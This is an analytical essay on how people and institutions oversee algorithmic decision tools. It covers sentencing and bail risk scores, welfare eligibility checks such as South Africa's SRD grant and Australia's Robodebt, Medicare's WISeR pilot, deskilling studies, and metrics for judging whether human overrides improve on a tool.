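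The judges and the tool's designers disagreed about what sentences are for. The designers wanted to identify the people least likely to reoffend, while the judges also cared about how much punishment a 19-year-old deserved. The judges' leniency toward young defendants is probably one reason the tool failed to meet its aims. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the share of nonviolent offenders who were incarcerated did not change. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. Even with a more accurate score, someone would still have to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

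The discretion that let judges spare young defendants also left room for prejudice. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool had widened racial gaps in sentencing statewide, but gaps did widen in the courts where it influenced judges most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts were also more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same high scores. In Kentucky, a pretrial risk tool intended as a bail reform increased racial disparities in releases, according to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

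An online experiment by Green and Chen, described in CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), found a similar pattern among members of the public. Participants were more likely to raise their estimate above the algorithm's when the defendant was Black. The CCC report, from a workshop of computer scientists and economists, concludes that unless officials follow a tool strictly, its outputs can meet a fairness requirement while the decisions do not, which matters for any fairness certificate.

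### Whether overrides improve decisions

If people reject good advice as well as bad, their overrides may do more harm than good. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random.

Angelova and colleagues' result concerns accuracy, but judges can override a tool for other reasons. If a Virginia judge spares a 19-year-old with a high risk score from prison and he reoffends, the decision counts as an error, even if the judge expected that he might reoffend and thought prison was wrong for him anyway. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research exaggerated judges' prediction errors for this reason. Judges have less room to pursue other aims when they set bail, because its legal purpose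 is narrower than that of a sentence. Bail is meant to get the defendant to court and protect the public. Angelova and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that many judges trust their own predictions too much.

A child protection trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), had a much better outcome. It ran in one Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have only minutes for each family and investigate about 30% of the reports. In the trial, the teams could look up a risk score for each child in about half of the families, chosen at random, while the program withheld the scores for the rest.

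The score ran from 1 to 20 and expressed how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. In about 76% of pairs made up of one child who was later removed and one who was not, the model gave the removed child the higher risk. It based its predictions mostly on the household's past contact with child protection services and did not use the new allegation.

The social workers knew this and had learned from examples why they should not rely on the score alone. A child with no history would get a low score, but state law required an investigation if the caller had clearly alleged sexual abuse. Another child might have a long history and a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation did not legally amount to abuse or neglect. Although nobody had to consult the score, the teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was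 available.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The teams investigated about as often as before but directed more of their investigations to children who were coming to harm. They did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some work piecing together a family's history, which left more time to discuss what had changed. So a tool can relieve time pressure by taking over routine work, and officials may then think harder about the rest.

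The evidence has limits. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations with a p-value of 0.046, barely below the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. They had chosen the six measures before the trial but not this way of combining them. Differences in harm between ethnic and income groups appeared to shrink, but these results were not significant, and only about 4% of the children were Black. Grimon and Mills also estimated that the workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but they had to rely on simulations because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide by itself.

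The Colorado tool gave the teams a prediction but no recommendation. A worker who decided against investigating a child with a score of 18 was therefore not overriding the tool, and she had no official recommendation to cite in her defence if the child came to harm. She also had to persuade her colleagues, because the team's decision had to be unanimous. Any of these features may have helped, but the trial did not test them separately. The trial still provides the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce, and it shows that people can use an algorithm's output well under the right conditions.

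### What a low override rate means

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. An excellent reviewer would override those 20 and accept the rest. A careless reviewer might override 20 at random, and would probably catch at most one of the wrong ones. Both override 2% of the recommendations. As a tool becomes more accurate, reviewers should override it less often, and it becomes harder to tell excellent reviewers from careless ones by counting overrides.

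The rate can also fall because the tool has changed. ICE officers objected to their program's recommendations very often at first and less often later. Koulish and Calvo report that the government had repeatedly edited the program to reduce objections by officers and supervisors, so the recommendations had in part moved towards the officers' views.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, came close to showing what a judge would have decided without a recommendation. Judges there decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one.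 A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

Court staff calculated the recommendation in every case but gave it to the judge only for even-numbered cases. Staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, so the choice was effectively random. The trial began in mid-2017, and Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from its first year. They found that showing the recommendation had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

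Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the same trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 75% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised the agreement rate by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in eighteen, so the 75% figure alone would overstate the tool's influence.

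Their counts also show that the overall effect looked so small because two opposite changes nearly cancelled out. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. Where the tool recommended a signature bond, cash bail fell from 15% to 11%. Overall, the judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the recommendation. Unlike the ICE officers, this judge moved towards the tool's recommendation whether it was for cash bail or a signature bond.

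Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge more accurate. This is difficult to measure, because nobody can observe whether a person who got cash bail would have returned to court on a signature bond. Random assignment provides a way round the problem. The number of people who got cash bail needlessly equals

(everyone who would have returned on a signature bond) − (those who got a signature bond and did return).

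The first quantity is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because cases were assigned to them at random, so it cancels out when the groups are compared. Among the 943 cases without the recommendation, the judge gave a signature bond to 487 people who returned to court and 218 who did not. Among the 948 cases with it, the figures were 484 and 221. The error rates for missed court dates therefore differ by less than one percentage point, although a real change of a few points could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

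Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool alone would have led to more mistakes than the judge in this court made by sometimes disagreeing with it, mainly because more people would have had to post cash bail they did not need. They estimated that a large language model would also have done worse than the judge. That result applies to a model available by late 2024. The judge never saw the model's answers, so the result does not show whether the judge would have caught its mistakes.

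The Dane County trial involved a single judge. In Virginia, only some judges appeared to use the risk score, so an average across a court system could combine judges who ignored the tool with others who always followed it.

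## How institutions lose the means to depart from the output

An official who distrusts the benefit score can override it only if the rules let her prefer the doctor's certificate, the claim reaches her, and she knows how to assess a back injury without the program's help. An agency can lose any of these conditions. It may write rules that make the score final, stop sending cases to the staff who could check them, or decide appeals on the same data that produced the refusal. After some years, the remaining staff may no longer be able to decide a case without the program. These losses can happen in any order, and one can occur without the others.

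### When the rules make a check final

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults whom the pandemic had left without an income. It paid R350 a month at first and has paid R370, or about 23 US dollars, since 2024. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks automatically whether applicants are poor enough. It looks for their names in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks their banks how much money they received that month. The system refuses the grant if the deposits exceed R624, the limit since August 2022.

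In April 2022, new regulations made the bank's answer override the databases whenever the two conflicted. If an unemployed woman receives R700 from her sister to buy school shoes for the sister's children, the check counts the R700 as her income. She loses that month's grant without any official asking what the money was for.

Two campaign groups challenged these rules, and the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*). The campaigners cited a 2021 report estimating that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%, partly because its unemployment data were one to two years old.

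According to the judgment, SASSA approved 10.9 million applications in March 2022. It approved 5.6 million in April, a fall of almost half. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) makes a common but misleading comparison between the 5.6 million and the 16 million beneficiaries at the start. The 16 million counts everyone who benefited in the early stages, not approvals in a single month. Applications also fell between March and April, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so SASSA approved about 69% in both months. Most of the drop in approvals therefore came from people who did not apply. The April regulations had closed every route except the online form, which would have kept out people without a smartphone or a connection. They had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and these figures don't show how much each change contributed.

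Much of this was adopted policy, since a minister had made the regulations. The meaning of "income" is less clear. The regulations excluded people who received income or financial support, but did not say that a loan or a gift counted. The bank check counted every deposit. The government defended this reading in court, but Twala rejected it, holding that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments.

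The National Treasury argued that a grant on this scale needs strong protection against fraud and that no other method could prove a person's income as reliably. It also said that a broader appeal process could correct wrongful refusals, and that leaving gifts and loans out of the test could cost up to R60 billion more a year. Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but found that the government was using these to keep eligible people out and save money. He noted that SASSA had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. He struck down both automated checks and the online-only rule, and ordered the government to plan for increases in the grant and the income limit.

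The government obtained leave to appeal in March 2025, according to GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. In *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, Damons (2026) reports that the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. By late November the court had not ruled, and about 8 million people were receiving the grant, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

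Even the government is unsure how much losing would cost. At the hearing it warned of up to R139 billion a year, but allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* gives a Treasury estimate of R74 billion, about twice the present cost, and says that between 3 and 13 million more people could qualify. Once a state has budgeted for the number of people its checks let through, correcting the checks will be expensive, whatever its officials think of them.

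### When cases no longer reach the staff

An agency can lose the means to catch errors without dismissing anyone, if it stops sending cases to the staff who could catch them. Australia did this with Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and claimed back welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings.

The welfare agency had long compared the earnings that people declared each fortnight with the annual income on their tax records. When the two disagreed, a compliance officer would usually seek payslips or ask the employer before claiming a debt. Robodebt left this checking to the recipient. The computer spread her annual income evenly over the year, and the agency wrote to her for an explanation of the difference. If she could not explain it, or never saw the letter, the agency treated the average as evidence that she owed a debt.

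Averaging gives wrong results for anyone with irregular work. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly declare no earnings while on benefits. Her annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would therefore count A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. An officer with her payslips would have seen the mistake at once.

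Senior officials could have stopped the whole scheme. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The government conceded the point in a test case in November 2019. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

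Michigan's unemployment agency went further and automated fraud accusations. Its system, MiDAS, compared what claimants had reported with employers' records, and in some cases spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud and impose a penalty without any employee looking at the file. The questionnaires often went to online accounts that claimants had stopped using once their benefits ended.

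The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed its old cases. It found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which employees had played some part. The system may have sent different kinds of cases to employees, so the gap does not measure exactly how much they helped. Even so, an employee's involvement did not guarantee a correct finding. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that more than 1,000 of the accused declared bankruptcy, and that in 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement covering 3,000 people.

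A different Michigan agency now uses an AI tool to check food-aid payments before it issues them. Its chief operating officer told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months, far more than a team of people could manage in a year. He said it had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 of the reviews. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language. The agency has reason to want more checks because a new federal law makes states with high error rates pay part of the cost of food aid. The tool's speed makes it attractive, but also means that staff could never repeat all its work by hand, though they could recheck a sample if the agency gave them time.

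### When a contractor makes the decision

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in which its own claims processors no longer judge certain treatments. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), began in six states on 1 January 2026 and will run for six years. It covers services that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and steroid injections for back pain.

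The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, describes the procedure in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). A doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient, and a technology company then decides whether the treatment meets Medicare's requirements. If the company says no, Medicare's claims processor must deny the claim. If the doctor treats the patient first and then sends in the bill, the company reviews the records before payment, and the processor follows the company's decision.

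Those processors used to do such reviews themselves, on a small percentage of claims, and CMS reimbursed their costs. CMS pays the new companies a share of the spending they prevent. The processor still issues the denial, but its own view of the treatment no longer affects the result.

CMS says the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and that AI does not make the final decision to refuse payment. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, only appropriately licensed clinicians may recommend non-payment, and CMS excludes emergencies and treatments where delay would put patients at substantial risk. The pilot also addresses a real problem, as average spending on skin substitutes rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. The companies have an incentive to refuse, but Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare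 Savings*, notes that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

Critics doubt that the clinician's signature is enough. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports their argument that busy clinicians will defer to the software, as the officials in Colorado and elsewhere sometimes did. Nobody has published figures on how often WISeR's clinicians disagree with the software.

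Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level and the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the AI, because requiring doctors to ask permission might have reduced treatment by as much if people had done all the reviewing.

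CMS kept some ability to check its contractors. Between January and March 2026 it wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in April CMS postponed two of the services to allow more time for preparation. Australia's welfare agency, by contrast, continued Robodebt for years despite far stronger warnings. But the public learned of the CMS letters only in October, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them.

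The pilot also raised the question of whether changing who reviews claims counts as making a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect so that Congress can reject them. CMS's parent department had not sent the WISeR notice because it considered it guidance. GAO disagreed in May 2026. It reasoned that a new review procedure can change which claims Medicare pays, even if the written criteria stay the same, and so substantially affects doctors and patients. An agency therefore cannot assume that giving decisions to a new reviewer is only an internal matter. GAO did not consider whether the companies' decisions were right. Senate Democrats used its finding to force a vote on ending the pilot, which they lost along party lines in July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

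### Appeals that cannot correct the system

An appeal lets an institution depart from an output if the person deciding it can consider new information. An independent tribunal decided South Africa's grant appeals, but from August 2021 the rules barred applicants from submitting evidence they had not given in the original application. The online application form had no place for supporting documents, so the woman with the R700 deposit could appeal but could not send the tribunal a letter from her sister.

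*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners told the appeal court that 99% of grant appeals failed, which they called a red flag. They also reported a 33% error rate in the databases, which makes it hard to believe that nearly all the refusals were correct, though the 99% figure alone would allow it. A tribunal that sees only the original application would tend to reach the original result. The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal was too narrow. Twala deleted the word "not" from the regulation, so that applicants "may" submit new evidence. He did not accept that a better appeal would excuse the faulty checks, and a person who needs the grant for food cannot wait for the appeal.

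In Australia, appeals against welfare debts sometimes succeeded but didn't help anyone else. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that heard these appeals ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in a higher forum, where a loss would have been public and harder to ignore. It cancelled or recalculated the debts of the people who had appealed and kept sending the same letters to others.

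WISeR is better designed in this respect. Appeals against its denials go through Medicare's existing process, which the contractor does not control, and a successful appeal costs the contractor money. But this safeguard protects only patients who appeal, so it does not help when a doctor expects a refusal and never proposes the treatment.

### When people lose the skill to decide unaided

All of these institutions could in principle change their rules and give the decisions back to their staff, but that works only if the staff can still make them. The evidence on whether people keep that ability comes from medicine and programming, because no comparable study has followed benefits officials.

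Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four centres in Poland. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera, done partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could see how doctors who had become used to the tool performed without it.

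The study covered 1,443 examinations without AI by 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true difference could be small.

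The loss could also have another cause, because the study compared two periods without a control group of doctors who never used the tool. The centres were busier in the second period, when they carried out 734 further examinations with AI, and tired doctors may find less. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but could not rule out every other change. They also did not follow doctors who stopped using the tool, so nobody knows whether the loss would last or disappear after a few weeks of unaided practice.

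New staff may never acquire the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested this with a randomised trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

Programmers with the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. Within that group, those who had the assistant write the code scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, scored 65% or more. The programmers chose how to use the assistant,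 so those who scored higher may simply have been more curious.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study, but the trial covered only a single session of about an hour, with a quiz straight afterwards. A programmer who scored badly might have caught up within a week of using the library. The trial measured learning, so it cannot show that experienced programmers forget what they already know.

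Together, the two studies suggest that an agency should not assume its staff could immediately go back to deciding cases without the score. The studies do not show that skill loss is inevitable or permanent. An agency could check whether its officials can still work unaided by having them decide some cases without the score, which would also give them practice. One possible test of augmentation is whether people are as capable without the system as they were before it was introduced.

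### What selection alone settles

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an arrangement that seems to avoid most of these losses. In 2026 it confirmed a trial of a machine-learning model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. The model does not decide whether a payment is wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department promises that a member of staff will always make that decision, and its permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said it would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly. Staff still examine evidence and reach conclusions, so they keep practising a skill that the Robodebt process no longer required.

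Selection still determines who has to go through a review. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of the programme's reviews find a payment error. If so, about four in five people under review have to prove that a correct claim is correct before staff can clear them. In the cost formula for thresholds, reviewing a claim with a 21% chance of error makes sense only if missing an error is at least 3.8 times as bad as a needless review (79 divided by 21). The department may well think it is, since it says the reviews have saved taxpayers £1.7 billion. The 21% figure covers the whole programme, and the new model might do better.

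The burden may also fall unevenly. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Even if staff treated everyone they reviewed the same, they would find more errors in the groups they reviewed more often and miss similar errors in other groups. Training the next version of the model on those results could reinforce the pattern.

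Claimants cannot easily object, because the department keeps some of the selection criteria confidential to stop people from gaming them. That concern is reasonable where fraud is involved, but the confidentiality means that a claimant can dispute the result of her review and not why she was selected. Staff can override the model by finding that a claim it flagged is correct, but they cannot override it on a claim they never see. To learn what the model misses, the department would have to review some claims chosen at random.

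## What it means to augment a person's capability

Whether the model that selects Universal Credit claims for review augments the judgement of staff depends on what "augment" means. The word can refer to any of the following:

- Performance gain. A person does better with the system than alone. Researchers who run experiments usually mean this by augmentation.
- Synergy. A person and a system together do better than either does alone.
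- Retained skill. A person's ability to do the work without the system stays the same or grows.
- Control. People can still change both the outcome of a case and the criterion that decides every case.

Synergy means that the person and the system together outperform either one alone, so it always includes a performance gain over the person alone. Apart from that, meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting another.

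### Meeting one standard and failing another

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe experiments in which people received equally accurate AI advice on different tasks. Participants spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the tool. This was a performance gain without synergy, because the tool alone was right 73% of the time and participants would have done better to accept all its answers. When participants classified pictures of birds, the tool alone was again right 73% of the time, but they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the tool.

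A website that wanted to remove fake reviews could use the tool alone, but a public body may not have that choice. Vaccaro and colleagues accept performance gain as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. They also see a case for involving people who are less accurate on average, if those people prevent rare but very harmful mistakes.

A driver with satellite navigation may find an unfamiliar address faster than she would alone, yet learn less about the city. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people who relied on GPS learned the layout of their surroundings more slowly and with more mistakes. The Polish colonoscopy study and the trial with programmers raise the same worry about professional skills. But the loss may depend on how people use the tool, since the paper also cites research that found benefits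 when people tried to solve a problem themselves first.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, requires that overseers have the opportunity, ability and resources to stop, override or modify a system's processes and outputs. The benefits official has some of this control if she can override the warehouse worker's refusal. But if nobody will reconsider the threshold of 60, the next claimant who scores 54 will face the same recommendation. By contrast, parliament can change Dutch speeding fines, but no official can excuse a driver.

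An official needs only the power to change the outcome of a case, as long as someone with authority can change the criterion, preferably after hearing from the officials who see its results. If the official set her own threshold for each claimant, she would be making policy without authority.

The child protection trial in Colorado did well by most of these standards. Its results suggested a performance gain and, less firmly, synergy. The teams could override any score, and they probably stayed in practice because they handled about half of the families without a score.

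### What hundreds of experiments found

In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some experiments measured accuracy and others speed or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. To calculate it, they subtracted one group's average from the other's and divided by the spread of individual results:

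g = c × (average with AI − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The factor c is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate differences. Suppose officials working alone get 70 out of 100 test cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If officials with a tool average 75.3, then g is about 0.53. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average official with the tool does better than about 70% of officials without it.

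The 2024 review found an effect size of g = 0.64 when it compared people using AI with people working alone. When it compared people using AI with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, g was −0.23. On average, AI helped people, but the better of the two working alone did better than the combination.

An October 2026 update found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the research, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The update covers only generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people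 or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

The two averages come from different groups of experiments, 451 in the first comparison and 54 in the second. A typical study of AI assistance measures whether people do better with the AI, but not whether the AI would have done as well without them.

Neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office. I², the estimated share of variation between results that is not due to sampling chance, exceeded 90% for both comparisons. The experiments differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and some combinations did far better than others. The narrow interval around 0.53 means the average is fairly certain, but an individual agency could still see a large gain or a loss.

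### When the combination works

Whether the person or the AI is better at the task explains some of the variation. In the 2024 review, combinations showed synergy when the person was better (g = 0.46) and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer, as the participants who classified birds apparently did. In the 2026 update, AI improved people's performance more when the AI was the stronger of the two, which is unsurprising, since a weak performer gains a lot from copying a strong one. A more accurate tool may therefore improve people's performance more but make synergy harder to achieve.

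Dividing the work also seems to help. In the update, both performance gain and synergy were greater when people and AI handled different parts of a task. For example, a benefits office might let a program assemble a claimant's earnings history and leave the medical question to an official. In most experiments in the 2024 review, however, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, with the person choosing last.

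The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference, while the update found a larger performance gain when the AI explained its answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a possible reason why results differ. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 review included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. With explanations and this feedback, g for synergy was 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31. An explanation may persuade people whether or not the AI is right, unless they can find out how often such explanations are wrong.

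If so, explanations may do little for many officials, such as a benefits officer, who rarely learns whether someone she refused would have qualified. But no experiment in the review gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The same caution applies to the update's findings about relative strength, division of labour and explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they treat the results as ideas to test.

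### The risks of an automated review

An automated review can keep up with a fast-moving field, but an early mistake affects every later stage. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT models to screen 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extract the numbers. A Claude model, from a different company, then checked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and it found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But finding no errors in 30 papers doesn't rule out errors in as many as one paper in ten. The researchers also checked samples themselves, and warn that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

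Small experiments reported larger performance gains than big ones. This can happen when researchers leave failed experiments unpublished, so the figure of 0.53 may be too high. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed unusual results, the figure fell to 0.45, and the shortfall against the better of person and AI shrank from −0.35 to −0.20.

The update also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so its averages do not cover tools like the benefit score, Virginia's risk score or ICE's detention program. The 2024 review comes closer to these tools because it mostly covered older kinds of AI. The update does not establish whether people keep their skills over time, and its performance measures do not show whether those people can change the criterion.

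### Three offices with the same tool

Suppose three offices each use the same tool on 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The tool gets 800 right, and the officials in each office would get 750 right working alone. An override flips the tool's answer, so it corrects a wrong output but makes a right one wrong.

Officials in Office A override 2% of outputs, whether or not the outputs are right. They correct 4 of the 200 wrong outputs and spoil 16 of the 800 right ones, so the office is right in 788 cases. Officials in Office B override 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. They correct 120 and spoil 40, so the office is right in 880 cases. Officials in Office C override 16% of outputs at random. They correct 32 and spoil 128, so the office is right in 704 cases.

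| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of the 200 wrong outputs | 4 | 120 | 32 |
| Overrides of the 800 right outputs | 16 | 40 | 128 |
| Override rate | 2% | 16% | 16% |
| Right decisions out of 1,000 | 788 | 880 | 704 |
| Override gap | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

Office A gets 38 more cases right than its officials would alone, so it has a performance gain. Yet the officials add no judgement, and the office would do better if they approved everything. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers compare the joint result only with that of the person alone, a test Office A would pass.

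The override rate is also a poor guide. It is 16% in both Office B and Office C, although B's officials correct most of the tool's mistakes and C's officials mainly add mistakes of their own.

The bottom row of the table separates them. The override gap is the override rate on wrong outputs minus the override rate on right ones:

override gap = P(override | output wrong) − P(override | output right)

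For Office B this is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. For Office A it is 0.02 − 0.02, and for Office C 0.16 − 0.16, so both score 0. Officials who approved everything would also score 0, and officials who overrode every wrong output and no correct ones would score 1. Medical researchers use the same subtraction, known as Youden's index, to judge how well a test distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones.

Several researchers separate people's willingness to follow advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) calculates how far each makes people fall short of an ideal decision-maker. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people distinguish signals from noise. In those terms, the officials in Offices A and C differ only in how willing they are to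 follow the tool, because neither group can tell when it is wrong.

A gap above zero does not guarantee synergy. If officials override 30% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, the gap is 0.20, but they correct 60 outputs and spoil 80. The office is then right in 780 cases, 20 fewer than the tool alone. Let p be the tool's accuracy, w the override rate on wrong outputs and r the override rate on right ones. Overrides improve on the tool when

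(1 − p) × w > p × r

which means that w / r must be greater than p / (1 − p). If the tool is right 80% of the time, officials have to be more than four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. At 95% they have to be more than 19 times as likely. This may be one reason why synergy is rare when the AI is the stronger partner.

A large gap does not guarantee that the tool is useful, either. Suppose the officials ignored it and decided every case themselves, and their mistakes were independent of the tool's. They would depart from 75% of its wrong outputs and 25% of its right ones, so the gap would be 0.50, almost as high as in Office B. But they would be right in only 750 cases. The gap indicates whether people's judgement affects the outcome in the right direction, but an assessor also needs the accuracy figures to know whether using people and the tool together is worthwhile.

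### What people override in practice

Real people can come close to Office C. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from an AI system that was right for exactly three-quarters of the listings in the experiment's pool. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, written explanations, or both.

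Participants were right in 61.8% of cases with the plainest display and 66.9% with the fullest. The fullest display seems to have helped by making them more willing to agree with the AI, but they were hardly any better at spotting its mistakes. With the plainest display, they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice, a gap of about 12 percentage points. With the fullest, they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%, a gap of about 13 points. Since the advice was usually right, agreeing more often was enough to raise their accuracy.

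Both groups did worse than the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice. Overall, participants turned correct answers into wrong ones more than twice as often as they corrected wrong ones. Seeing the two separate assessments agree made them more likely to follow the advice, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. Professional car dealers, whom the experiment excluded, might have done better. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the advice improved performance.

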